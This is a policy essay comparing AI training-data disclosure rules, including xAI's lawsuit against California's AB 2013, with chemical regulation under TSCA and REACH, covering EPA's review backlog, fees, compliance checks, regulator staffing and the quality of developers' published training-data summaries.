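On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law. To get a suspension, xAI had to show that it would probably win the case. It did establish that it had standing to sue. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the threat of enforcement was credible because xAI had published only a limited summary and California had declined to rule out enforcement.

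The takings claim failed because it was too general. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). A company can be reluctant to prove it has a secret by describing it, but courts can receive such evidence under seal, so xAI could make a stronger case later.

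xAI's free speech claim came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces Judge Bernal's reasoning at length. He decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a state to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he also thought that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use, and he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win.

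On vagueness, Bernal noted that xAI had easily used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint. The law's list of 12 topics, though not exhaustive, was also probably clear enough.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that AB 2013 compels "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually litigates in favour of free speech, supported the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its argument that courts should review laws requiring accurate commercial information under a relaxed standard.

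The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, because almost any fact about a product could help some customer. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the original case until it does, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a victory for California would leave the constitutional questions open.

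### How far the precedents reach

Both sides on the takings question rely on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. Monsanto had given EPA safety data to register pesticides, and objected when EPA proposed to publish some of it and use it to evaluate competitors' products. The court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but held that whether disclosing them was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

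| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | EPA would protect data that the company marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After September 1978 | EPA could use the data and publish safety information | No, because Monsanto knew the terms |

On this reasoning, a developer has a weak claim over any model it builds after a disclosure law takes effect. xAI's claim is strongest for the models it built before California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, since it can no longer choose to stay out of the market. Hattingh answers that AI was a new industry with almost no rules, and that developers could not reasonably have assumed it would stay unregulated.

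*Monsanto* also implies that a government may have to pay compensation if it promises to keep training-data reports secret and later publishes them. Lawmakers who expect to want more openness should therefore write expiry dates and exceptions to that secrecy into the law from the start. The same reasoning favours legislating early, before developers have relied on secrecy for years.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly*, decided by a federal appeals court in Boston in 2002, is more helpful to xAI. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of weight, except for a few common ones such as tobacco and water. State officials could publish the lists if they thought this might reduce health risks. The court struck the requirement down as a taking. As xAI points out, the court wanted a state to show more than a possible benefit before destroying valuable secrets.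 The lists would also have made the companies' recipes much easier to copy.

But Massachusetts wanted something close to the recipe, whereas AB 2013 requires a high-level summary. The First Circuit's decisions also don't bind the Ninth Circuit. *Reilly* would be a more serious obstacle to a law requiring developers to publish the name of every dataset and its share of the training mixture, which is roughly what many supporters of public disclosure want.

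The cases also differ on whether government can demand trade secrets as a condition of sale. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated a pesticide registration as a valuable benefit that the company received in exchange for its data. The lead opinion in *Reilly* rejected that reasoning for ordinary permission to sell a legal product. California may argue that developers accept its terms by doing business there, and whether that argument succeeds may depend on which reasoning a court follows.

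Precedents on compelled speech bear on whether a law should make companies publish information or file it with a regulator. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report to the attorney general on how they moderated content. Sending information to an official therefore does not by itself satisfy the First Amendment. But those reports covered contested subjects such as hate speech, and the attorney general published them. In 2025, the same court was more accepting of an Oregon drug-price law that required reporting to the state. According to PPC Land, Bernal relied on that case to distinguish laws that make companies address the public directly from laws that make them report to government. A law requiring confidential filings limited to facts about data would probably be easier to defend than AB 2013.

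### Filing in confidence

Confidential filing would address much of the objection to AB 2013. In its motion, the company complains that developers have no way to mark information as confidential, and Hattingh thinks disclosure to regulators could plausibly serve some of the public interest. Rivals would see a filing only if it leaked, so a regulator could ask for suppliers' names and exact proportions.

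Confidential information submitted to regulators can leak. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency revealed that hackers had accessed documents submitted for the approval of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, and some of the documents appeared online the following month. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system belonging to the US government's cybersecurity agency, in which American chemical plants had filed information about their hazardous materials and security. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files but warned companies that the hackers might have seen them.

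A registry of training data would be a better target for theft than any single company because it would hold several leading developers' methods in one place. A thief could learn from a filing which supplier held the most valuable or dangerous collections, even if the filing contained no data. TSCA makes it a crime for an official to deliberately disclose protected information, but that penalty would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

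A regulator can limit the damage from a leak by holding less information. The developer could keep the detailed file on its own systems and send the regulator a short summary with a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the file. An official who later inspected the file could use the hash to confirm that it was the original. However, nobody in government would read the details before release unless officials visited the developer.

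Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding the regulator's mistakes. In 2022, EPA approved new chemicals that Chevron planned to make at a refinery in Mississippi, using oil derived from waste plastic. In 2023, ProPublica and the Guardian reported that EPA had estimated a lifetime cancer risk of one in four for people continuously exposed to emissions from one of the chemicals. EPA said its estimates were very conservative. A local residents' group sued, and in September 2024 EPA told the court that it might have approved them in error and asked to reconsider.

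The reporters needed only EPA's risk estimate and its decision, not the names of those chemicals, which EPA had withheld as confidential. An AI regulator could likewise keep a developer's suppliers and data mixture secret while publishing its own assessment of the model, including the hazards it considered and the conditions it imposed. It could also publish a redacted version of the filing by following TSCA, which requires a company that claims secrets to submit a second copy with the secrets removed. Outsiders can see from the public copy roughly what the company has withheld, so they can challenge specific omissions.

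## Whether an agency could review what it receives

A confidential filing is useful only if the agency has people to read it. The law has required EPA to make a finding on every new chemical for ten years, and EPA has been late with these findings for most of that time.

### EPA's record on deadlines

EPA says its workload increased about fivefold because it had to make a finding on every notice, instead of on about 20% as before 2016. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time in the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022.

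The fivefold figure would hold only if companies had kept filing at the same rate. EPA usually received at least 600 premanufacture notices a year before 2016, according to *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (Engler, 2026), a statement to a Senate committee by a former EPA chemist who now works for a law firm with chemical clients. At 20%, that meant about 120 determinations a year. In fiscal year 2017, EPA received 416 notices and owed a determination on each, so the number required more than tripled. In fiscal year 2024, it received only 167 notices, about 40% more than the old number of determinations. Each determination probably takes longer than before because EPA must also consider reasonably foreseeable uses that the company doesn't plan.

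Few late reviews break the law, because a company can agree to stop the 90-day clock. According to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), EPA officials said they obtained these voluntary suspensions in almost all cases that took longer than 90 days. A company has little reason to refuse if the alternative is a quick, unfavourable finding. The suspensions probably also explain why EPA can miss the deadline so often without refunding most of its fees.

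The most recent count of overdue notices is in the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), which lists 453 chemicals under review on 28 May 2026, of which 307 had waited more than a year. The council is an industry group that campaigns for faster reviews. Its total is close to EPA's own, but appears to include notices on which EPA is waiting for the company. In April 2025, EPA put 136 of its 427 pending notices in that category. Beveridge & Diamond's larger count of 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January, seems to include applications for exemptions.

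### Two years of work

EPA had 427 notices pending on 1 April 2025 and had completed 216 in fiscal year 2024. Dividing one by the other gives the time EPA would need to clear the pile if no new notices arrived:

427 ÷ 216 ≈ 2 years

That estimate is favourable. Companies withdrew 34 of the 216 notices, and excluding those raises it to 2.3 years. EPA later slowed down, completing 126 notices in the first ten months of fiscal year 2025. At that rate, the same backlog would take 2.8 years to clear.

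EPA received 192 new notices in fiscal year 2024, so it reduced the backlog by only 24. At that rate, it would need about 18 years to clear the backlog.

The last column uses EPA's figures to trace the backlog back to 2016. It subtracts all the notices EPA had completed from all the valid notices it had received.

| Fiscal year | Received | Completed | Pending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from 22 June) | 493 | 35 | 458 |
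| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 423 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 574 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 374 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 249 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 302 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 384 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 439 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 415 |
| 2025 (to 1 April) | 84 | 72 | 427 |

The backlog is about as large now as it was a few months after the amended law took effect. Congress applied the new duty immediately, even to notices EPA already had, so the agency started with several hundred cases and no time to hire. Since then it has roughly kept pace with new filings but has not cleared the original backlog. An AI law could avoid this by setting a start date a year or two after the regulator receives its budget, and by covering only models released after that date.

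Newer notices may be moving faster, but the evidence is skewed towards quick decisions. *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, a review by practising lawyers (Prero, Culleen and colleagues), reports that EPA took less than six months on average over the 18 notices that it both received and decided in fiscal year 2025, compared with several years for notices in general. Those 18 could not have taken more than 12 months, because EPA received and decided them within one fiscal year.

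### Why EPA falls behind

EPA blames the delays on a lack of resources, above all too few staff. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays, which they attributed to inadequate staffing, inexperienced reviewers and other causes. Nine of them wanted EPA to hire more reviewers. The sample was too small to represent the industry, but the companies had first-hand experience of the process.

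Engler disputes this explanation, arguing that EPA's output did not change substantially after Congress increased its budget in fiscal year 2023. EPA's published totals fit that argument poorly. Not counting withdrawals, the agency decided 106 notices that year and 182 the next. Some delay would be expected because new staff need time to learn the work. Output fell again in 2025, however.

GAO thinks management is also at fault. It found that EPA's new-chemicals division did not follow most of the 13 practices that GAO recommends for running a federal programme. For example, the division drafted a strategic plan in 2024 without identifying the resources needed to meet its goals. As of February 2026, the plan was unfinished and both of GAO's recommendations were still open. After reorganising the chemicals office in October 2025, EPA had also paused a plan for hiring and keeping staff.

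The best evidence for the management explanation comes from a drive to clear applications for low-volume exemptions. EPA (2025) says it set up a dedicated team from existing staff, grouped similar applications and raised the number of exemption risk assessments from 15 a month to 53. But EPA's monthly statistics suggest that the drive slowed work on full notices. The agency completed about 16 risk assessments a month on full notices in the six months before the drive, then 11 in April 2025 and 7 in May, while it was under way. Total output still rose, though exemption applications are probably quicker to assess.

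Some of the delay comes from filings that companies correct or add to after EPA has started work. EPA calls the extra work "rework", and it accounted for 80 of the 258 risk assessments (31%) that the agency completed between October 2024 and March 2025. The count doesn't show who was responsible, because EPA also redoes an assessment when a company answers its questions or challenges its assumptions. EPA's December 2024 rule on what a notice must contain aimed partly to reduce rework. Engler accepts that poor filings cause some delays but says that thorough ones, with many toxicity studies, wait in the queue too.

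Engler puts most of the blame on vague legal tests. EPA has to decide whether a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk or is "not likely to", and Congress did not say how certain EPA must be. In practice, Engler says, EPA restricts any chemical whose hazard is more than low, because somebody might one day exceed a safe level. One client made a biodegradable laundry ingredient that EPA restricted over possible harm to aquatic life. By the company's calculation, a single site would have to process seven times the total annual production to exceed EPA's threshold. Engler also describes a client who submitted the same information twice and received different answers. Companies can spend months negotiating the terms of an order, and Engler says they skip optional tests because good results don't shorten the review.

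Engler was testifying for an industry coalition that wants lighter rules, so the examples are probably among the worst it could find. Still, the backlog figures partly support the argument. EPA cut the backlog from 574 to 249 in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, when about 72% of its findings allowed the chemical without restrictions. The backlog grew to 439 by the end of fiscal year 2023, and the share allowed without restrictions was 24% in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. EPA can finish sooner when it finds no unreasonable risk, because it doesn't need to issue an order. In fiscal year 2017, however, EPA completed 485 notices while restricting most of the chemicals it decided on.

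Faster reviews may also have been worse. In 2021, several EPA scientists alleged that managers had pressed them to play down the hazards of new chemicals. EPA's inspector general found in 2024 that managers had retaliated against some of them for their scientific objections.

Politicians blame each other for the backlog. *EPA Official Touts Controversial TSCA Reforms* (Kelleher 2026) reports that Douglas Troutman, who runs EPA's chemicals office, said in February 2026 that the backlog had grown because the Biden administration chose to concentrate on other work. The backlog did grow in those years, but it was already about 500 in 2019, under the first Trump administration, according to an EPA official quoted by Bloomberg Law. The number of pending full notices has also risen slightly since the second Trump administration took office.

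Each explanation probably accounts for part of the delay. The staffing and legal explanations are also connected, because the number of reviewers an agency needs depends on how much certainty the law requires. An AI regulator would need many more staff if the law required it to find every model "safe" than if it only had to look for a short list of hazards.

A long queue also forces an agency to choose what to review first. EPA now gives priority to new chemicals meant for data centres, if the company filed on or after 29 September 2025. Other companies wait longer, whatever the risks of their products. Six of the 19 manufacturers told GAO that the review process gave existing chemicals an advantage.

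### Who pays for reviews

TSCA lets EPA charge companies fees to cover part of its costs. Since 2024 the fee for a full premanufacture notice has been $37,000, with a large discount for small companies. EPA received 156 premanufacture notices in fiscal year 2025, by Engler's count, so these fees could have raised at most about $6 million.

EPA also charges manufacturers a shared fee of about $4.3 million for evaluating a high-priority existing chemical. The first half is due 180 days after EPA publishes the evaluation's final scope. By June 2026, EPA had missed its deadline to publish the scope for each of five chemicals. According to Beveridge & Diamond, it could therefore no longer collect the first half of those fees before its authority was due to expire on 30 September. The delays postponed about $10.7 million in fees.

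September's stopgap law extended EPA's authority to charge fees only to 11 December 2026, as Bergeson explains. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) wrote on 12 November that Congress might still renew it before the new members arrive in January, because fees bring in revenue. If Congress doesn't act, EPA will lose that authority but will still have to review companies' notices.

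EPA also faces proposed cuts to its general budget. Beveridge & Diamond reports that the agency's request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the equivalent of 61 full-time staff from its TSCA work. In June a House committee recommended $2.3 billion for the account that funds much of EPA's programme work, about $0.8 billion less than the year before.

An AI regulator could raise money from fees more easily. Suppose it employed 50 people at a full cost of $300,000 each, or $15 million a year, and received 95 notices. Each notice would have to bring in about $158,000. That is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model, but it would ruin a two-person start-up, so the fee could rise with the computing power used or the company's revenue. A few large developers would then pay most of the regulator's budget, so the law should fix the amounts in advance and give the fees no expiry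 date. Otherwise developers could bargain over the regulator's funding every few years, as chemical companies now do over EPA's.

### The 2026 drafts

The House's TSCA draft would revise many parts of the act, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments*. The Senate's draft would sort reviews of new chemicals into tiers, some lighter than others, and let accredited outside assessors do some of the work.

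Tiers make sense for an agency that cannot examine everything in equal depth. EPA already has a simple version, the low-volume exemption, which is based on quantity. Tiers based on hazard would direct staff time better, but someone would have to judge the hazard before assigning a tier, and that judgment is a large part of the review. The exemption drive also suggests that a faster review track can take reviewers away from the slower one unless each has its own staff.

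Outside assessors would add capacity without federal hiring. The main danger is that companies would choose and pay their own assessors. Europe has long relied on private bodies to certify medical devices. Until 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German body it paid, kept certifying its quality system. TÜV said the company had deceived it.

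This problem would be worse for AI because a few developers would be the assessors' main customers and would also control access to the models and training records. A regulator could reduce it by assigning assessors itself, paying them from a pool of fees, and repeating a random sample of their reviews.

The Senate draft has little chance of passing in its present form. Democrats gave both drafts a "chilly reception", according to Beveridge & Diamond, and will control both houses from January. Aidala expects Congress to leave out substantive changes if it renews the fees this year.

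### Checking a share of the files

REACH avoids a queue of this kind by letting companies start production before ECHA has judged their data. ECHA then has to check only a share of the dossiers, originally at least 5% in each tonnage band. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum to 20%, to be met by the end of 2023 for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year and by the end of 2027 for the rest. From 2009 to the end of 2023, ECHA checked about 15,000 registrations, or roughly 21% of the full registrations it held. It opens about 300 checks a year, and because companies register jointly, one check can cover several companies' registrations.

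ECHA chooses most dossiers because something about them looks worrying, so its 20% should find more problems than a random 20%. The other four-fifths depend on companies' honesty and their fear of a check. Suppose a missing study would cost a company *C*, the chance of a check is *p*, and a company that is caught pays a fine *F* and must do the study anyway. Leaving the study out saves money on average unless

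*F* > *C* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If *p* is 20%, the fine has to be more than four times the cost of the study, or over €400,000 for a €100,000 study. If the only consequence is an order to supply the study, the company loses nothing by waiting.

AI developers are easier to deter, because the EU can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A regulator could therefore check a fairly small share of training-data notices and still deter false ones. But a check after release comes too late for a model with public weights. The regulator would do better to review notices in a few hazardous categories before release, including those for any open-weight model trained on hazardous data, and sample the rest afterwards.

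### How many notices an AI regulator would receive

The AI Accountability Lab counted 80 published training-data summaries and 46 missing ones in the EU over about 16 months since the duty to publish them began. That suggests roughly 95 models a year. The true figure could be higher or lower, because one summary can cover several versions of a model and some developers never offer their models in the EU.

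The number of reviewers needed is the number of notices multiplied by the weeks of work on each, divided by about 44 working weeks a year. The table uses 95 notices and shows the result for different amounts of work per notice.

| What the regulator does | Reviews a year | Weeks of work on each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that every filing is complete | 95 | 1 | 2 |
| Reads every filing carefully | 95 | 6 | 13 |
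| Investigates the 20 most capable models | 20 | 40 | 18 |
| Reads every filing carefully, if every model needs a new one each month | 1,140 | 6 | 155 |

The weeks are guesses, but the comparison between the rows doesn't depend much on them. A small team could read one filing per model. Treating every monthly update as a new model would take about 12 times as many people, which is another reason to require a new notice only for changes that matter.

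An agency could not review notices from everyone who modifies a model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, passed two million models in 2025, many of them modified versions of others. If only one in a thousand needed a notice, the agency would receive 2,000, more than ten times as many as EPA gets in a year.

Existing agencies have enough staff on paper for a modest scheme, but none could spare many people for training data without hiring. In 2025 the EU's AI Office said it had more than 125 staff, who also handle AI policy, research funding and the rest of the AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but its job is to test models and do research, and it has no power to demand a filing. The US centre for testing AI models is smaller, with probably a few dozen people.

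To tell a harmless chemistry dataset from a dangerous one, reviewers would need to understand both chemistry and how models learn, and AI companies pay people with that expertise far more than governments do. One manufacturer told GAO that EPA's delays came partly from attrition and a shortage of specialists in human health, a much less fashionable field than AI.

Releases also come in bursts. With a two-week wait, the regulator would have about four filings open at once on average, and would need about three people on each to finish six weeks' work in time. If ten developers filed in the same two weeks, it would need 30 people. EPA deals with peaks by asking companies to suspend the review period, but a developer whose rival has just released a model is unlikely to agree. The law has to specify what happens when the regulator runs out of time. If releases can go ahead, filings in the busiest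 weeks will get the least review, but if they have to wait, a backlog will block new models until it clears.

### Using AI to read the filings

AI could do much of the reading involved in a review. *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (Borst, 2025) describes two tools that EPA was planning. One would search databases for a new chemical and for similar chemicals with known effects. EPA estimated in an internal inventory that this tool might save hundreds of staff hours on each review or evaluation. The other would summarise scientific studies. EPA listed 103 AI projects of all kinds in August 2025, up from 17 in late 2024. Its policy bars staff from relying on AI-generated answers without checking them thoroughly.

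The scientists Borst interviewed worried more about the data than the software. Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that companies own much of the relevant toxicity data and keep it secret. Bhavik Bakshi of Arizona State University was building an open model of the US chemical industry until the EPA cancelled the grant that funded it. Tamara Kneese, of the research institute Data & Society, suspected that the real aim was to reduce environmental protection.

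Tools that speed up reading would help with only some of EPA's pending notices. Of the 427 pending in April 2025, 189 were in risk assessment, where these tools might help most. Another 136 were waiting for companies to send information or sign orders.

Training-data filings suit review by software better than chemical notices do. A developer could submit a full index of its sources, or even samples of the text, and the regulator's software could search millions of entries for pathogen protocols or questions from safety tests, which no human team of realistic size could do. Developers would have little reason to submit a vague paragraph to save reviewers' time, so the regulator could demand far more detail.

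The regulator would have to choose carefully which AI model it used to read filings, because the companies that build the best models are the ones it would be reviewing. If it used a developer's own model to review that developer's filing, nobody could be sure the review was impartial, and sending the filing to a competitor's servers would reveal trade secrets. An open-weight model running on the government's own computers avoids both problems, though it would be somewhat weaker. Staff could plant known problems in some filings to measure how many the model missed. They would also have to read a random sample themselves, including filings where the model found nothing.

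## Missing and unverifiable information

Even a well-staffed agency with good software can't review information that nobody has produced, and it may not be able to tell whether a plausible filing is true. Chemical regulators have struggled mostly with missing data. AI regulators have that problem too, along with the harder one of verifying what developers file. A laboratory can buy a chemical and repeat a disputed test, but almost nobody could afford to repeat a leading model's training to check whether its developer described the data correctly.

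### Why companies avoided testing

The original TSCA required companies to submit any test results they had, but not to run tests. Testing a new chemical was therefore risky for a company and had little benefit. EPA could use bad results to restrict the chemical, and it acted on only about one new chemical in nine, so good results rarely changed the outcome.

Black (2005), in *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation*, reports an estimate by Charles Auer, who then ran EPA's toxics office, that the data EPA wanted would cost about $250,000 per chemical. Suppose a company thought there was a 10% chance of a bad result, which would cost it $2 million in restrictions and lost sales. On average, testing would cost it

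$250,000 + (10% × $2,000,000) = $450,000

The company would get good results nine times in ten, so good results would have to be worth at least $500,000 to justify the cost of testing. They were seldom worth that much, because most untested chemicals passed review anyway.

Auer argued that compulsory testing could hold back innovation, because companies would have to pay for tests before they knew whether anyone wanted the chemical. According to GAO, companies had started making only about half of the new chemicals that EPA had reviewed by 2005, so they would have spent much of the money on chemicals that never reached the market. This is a good reason to delay tests until production reaches a certain volume, as REACH does, but a weak reason never to require them.

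Companies also waited for each other before testing older chemicals. In 1998, EPA and industry set up a voluntary programme to collect basic data on about 2,800 chemicals made in large volumes. By 2005, companies had still not agreed to test 300 of them. Some American manufacturers would pay only if foreign competitors shared the cost, and the competitors refused. REACH solves this problem by requiring registrants to split the cost of tests.

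### What the notices contained

The best early evidence is *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (1983), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. Its staff recorded which of 45 items of information appeared in each of 740 notices, including those EPA received in the programme's first two years.

| Information in the notice | Share of notices |
|---|---|
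| Identity, volume, uses, number of workers exposed, disposal | More than 90% |
| By-products | 67% |
| Everything the law listed by name | 62% |
| Extra physical or chemical measurements | 96% |
| At least one item on toxicity | 53% |
| Any test related to cancer, birth defects or mutations | 17% |

Companies mostly supplied the information the law listed, but they were much less likely to have toxicity results, especially on the three effects that Congress singled out for concern in TSCA.

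Companies reported toxicity data more often for consumer products and for chemicals they later manufactured, which suggests that they did some testing where it mattered most. But about 30% of the notices for consumer chemicals other than polymers, which are less risky, had no toxicity data even when the company planned to make more than 10,000 kilograms a year. The study counted only whether data were present and did not assess their quality.

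By 2005, according to GAO, EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The drop from 53% may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier study counted any single item on toxicity and EPA's figure was an estimate. Michael Walls of the American Chemistry Council told Black that it was wrong to think companies filed with no information, and that a company would be "remiss" not to supply data on a chemical to which people could be exposed. Walls's statement and EPA's estimate can both be right, since a notice can include a lot of information about a chemical's boiling point and uses but nothing about its effects on people.

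The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged the costs of a fixed list of tests. Some results would be useless for some chemicals, and a company that omits a pointless test saves money at no risk to anyone. A fixed list is more useful when neither the company nor EPA realises that an important result is missing. Training data would probably produce many such cases, because a developer may not know that a crawled archive contains dangerous material until it looks.

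### Estimating toxicity from structure

EPA fills most of the gaps by structure-activity prediction, the method in the example of the paint additive. Staff search the scientific literature and EPA's own files for the new chemical's closest tested relative. For some effects they use equations. A common form for the concentration that kills half the fish in a test is

log(lethal concentration) = *a* − *b* × log(*K*)

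where *K* measures how strongly the chemical prefers fat to water, and *a* and *b* come from chemicals that laboratories have already tested. For many simple organic chemicals *b* is about 0.9, so a chemical ten times as soluble in fat is lethal at about an eighth of the concentration.

Predicting toxicity from chemical structure works for fish because many simple chemicals kill them in the same way, by building up in cell membranes. Damage to a particular organ is harder to predict because it often depends on what the body turns the chemical into. Hexane, a common solvent, can destroy nerves in the hands and feet because the body converts it into a compound that attacks them. Heptane has one more carbon atom and a very similar structure, but does little of this damage.

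GAO describes two checks of the method. In 1993, EPA and the EU compared EPA's predictions with test results that companies had filed in Europe. EPA was good at recognising chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but less good with those that break down readily, partly because its model measured a different stage of the process. In 2001, the manufacturer PPG Industries compared predictions for polymers with laboratory results. The predictions were highly accurate for rainbow trout but wrong about 25% of the time for algae growth.

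Neither result shows how well EPA predicts long-term harm to people, critics' main concern. Karen Florini, a lawyer at the advocacy group Environmental Defense, told Black that reliable models did not exist for many long-term health effects other than cancer. EPA replied that it used the models only for screening, and that they were more likely to flag a safe chemical than to miss a dangerous one. But EPA based that belief on limited studies, and it would seldom learn of dangerous chemicals it had missed, because companies had no duty to test a chemical after it passed the screen. TSCA's secrecy rules also prevented EPA from sharing companies' data with foreign governments that were trying to improve the same models.

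Structure-activity prediction has no good equivalent for AI training data. A regulator that received a vague filing could compare the model with an earlier one trained on data from similar sources, but it would have no collection of tested datasets from which to estimate *a* and *b*.

### Required tests and their substitutes

REACH requires test results, but its dossiers have gaps too. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the German Environment Agency screened about 1,900 dossiers for substances registered at 1,000 tonnes or more a year, the group for which REACH requires the most tests. They used a fixed decision procedure to check several requirements, such as long-term toxicity, harm to reproduction, genetic damage and breakdown in the environment. They marked each one compliant, non-compliant or "complex", meaning they could not judge it without closer study.

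The agencies rated many requirements as complex, often because the company had argued that it did not need to run the standard test, so they examined those arguments in a second phase. By 2018 they had found that about a third of the dossiers failed at least one requirement, about a third complied, and the rest were still too complex to judge. The assessors mainly checked whether the required information was there and did not re-examine every study, so a dossier could pass with a badly run test. A failed dossier means that the company had not shown what the law requires, not that the chemical is dangerous.

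REACH allows these arguments to make animal testing a last resort. A company can ask for a waiver if a test is technically impossible or would give no useful information. For example, it doesn't have to test a substance's short-term effects on fish if the substance barely dissolves in water. It can also rely on read-across, which means using test results from a similar substance.

Read-across uses the same reasoning as EPA's predictions, but the company chooses which tested substance to compare with its own. EPA's staff try to err on the side of caution, whereas a company with three similar tested substances to choose from has a reason to pick the one that looks safest. ECHA expects the company to explain why the two substances should behave alike, and often finds the explanation inadequate when it opens a compliance check. But the automated check at registration confirms only that the field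 is filled in.

A law that required AI developers to search their data would invite similar substitutes. A developer might argue that it had already searched an earlier version of the same archive, or that a supplier had searched the collection before selling it. Some of these substitutes would be adequate, so forbidding them all would waste money. The regulator would need rules on which substitutes it accepts, and someone to read the justifications for the most important datasets before release.

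### What AI developers have published

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five days after the EU began requiring AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for either model, only very brief descriptions in the documents released with them.

In January 2026, as part of Mozilla-supported research, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of the content used to train general-purpose AI models. They report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that they found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that it had not labelled as a summary. They scored all five documents out of 242 points, giving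 full, half or no credit for each question and more weight to important questions. The points covered transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether a reader could find and understand it).

Apertus, a model from a Swiss public research initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

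Most large developers published summaries once enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, now grades summaries by the same method. It has graded 64 of the 80 it has found.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (Nvidia) | B | C+ |
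| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

Every OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta summary that the lab has graded received a D+ for usefulness. Small open developers ranked highest, which shows that the form is not too hard to fill in, but some of them had less to report. Bria, which trained an image model only on licensed pictures, got full marks in several sections because the form requires little detail about licensed data.

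The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes gaps in the weaker summaries. Most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could work out which pages it contained. Some hedged about what they had done. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. On the form, providers are asked to name the websites that supplied the most scraped content, but none had done so.

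xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) shows how a provider can fill in that field without answering it. Where the form asks for domain names, xAI entered types of site, such as "patent and technical databases" and "community sites". It listed no large public dataset, and wrote that its main source was material publicly available on the internet. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, the field for private datasets adds that they include licensed images and custom datasets made for AI training, but gives no supplier's name.

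Some answers do distinguish one developer from another. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 summaries and found that the yes-or-no questions about sources were the most informative. Meta, OpenAI and xAI had used all six kinds of source, while Apertus had used only public datasets. The size bands were nearly useless, since GPT-5.5 shared the top band with an open model of only three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google answered only three of the six source questions, and Maynard reads the blanks as "not stated" rather than "no".

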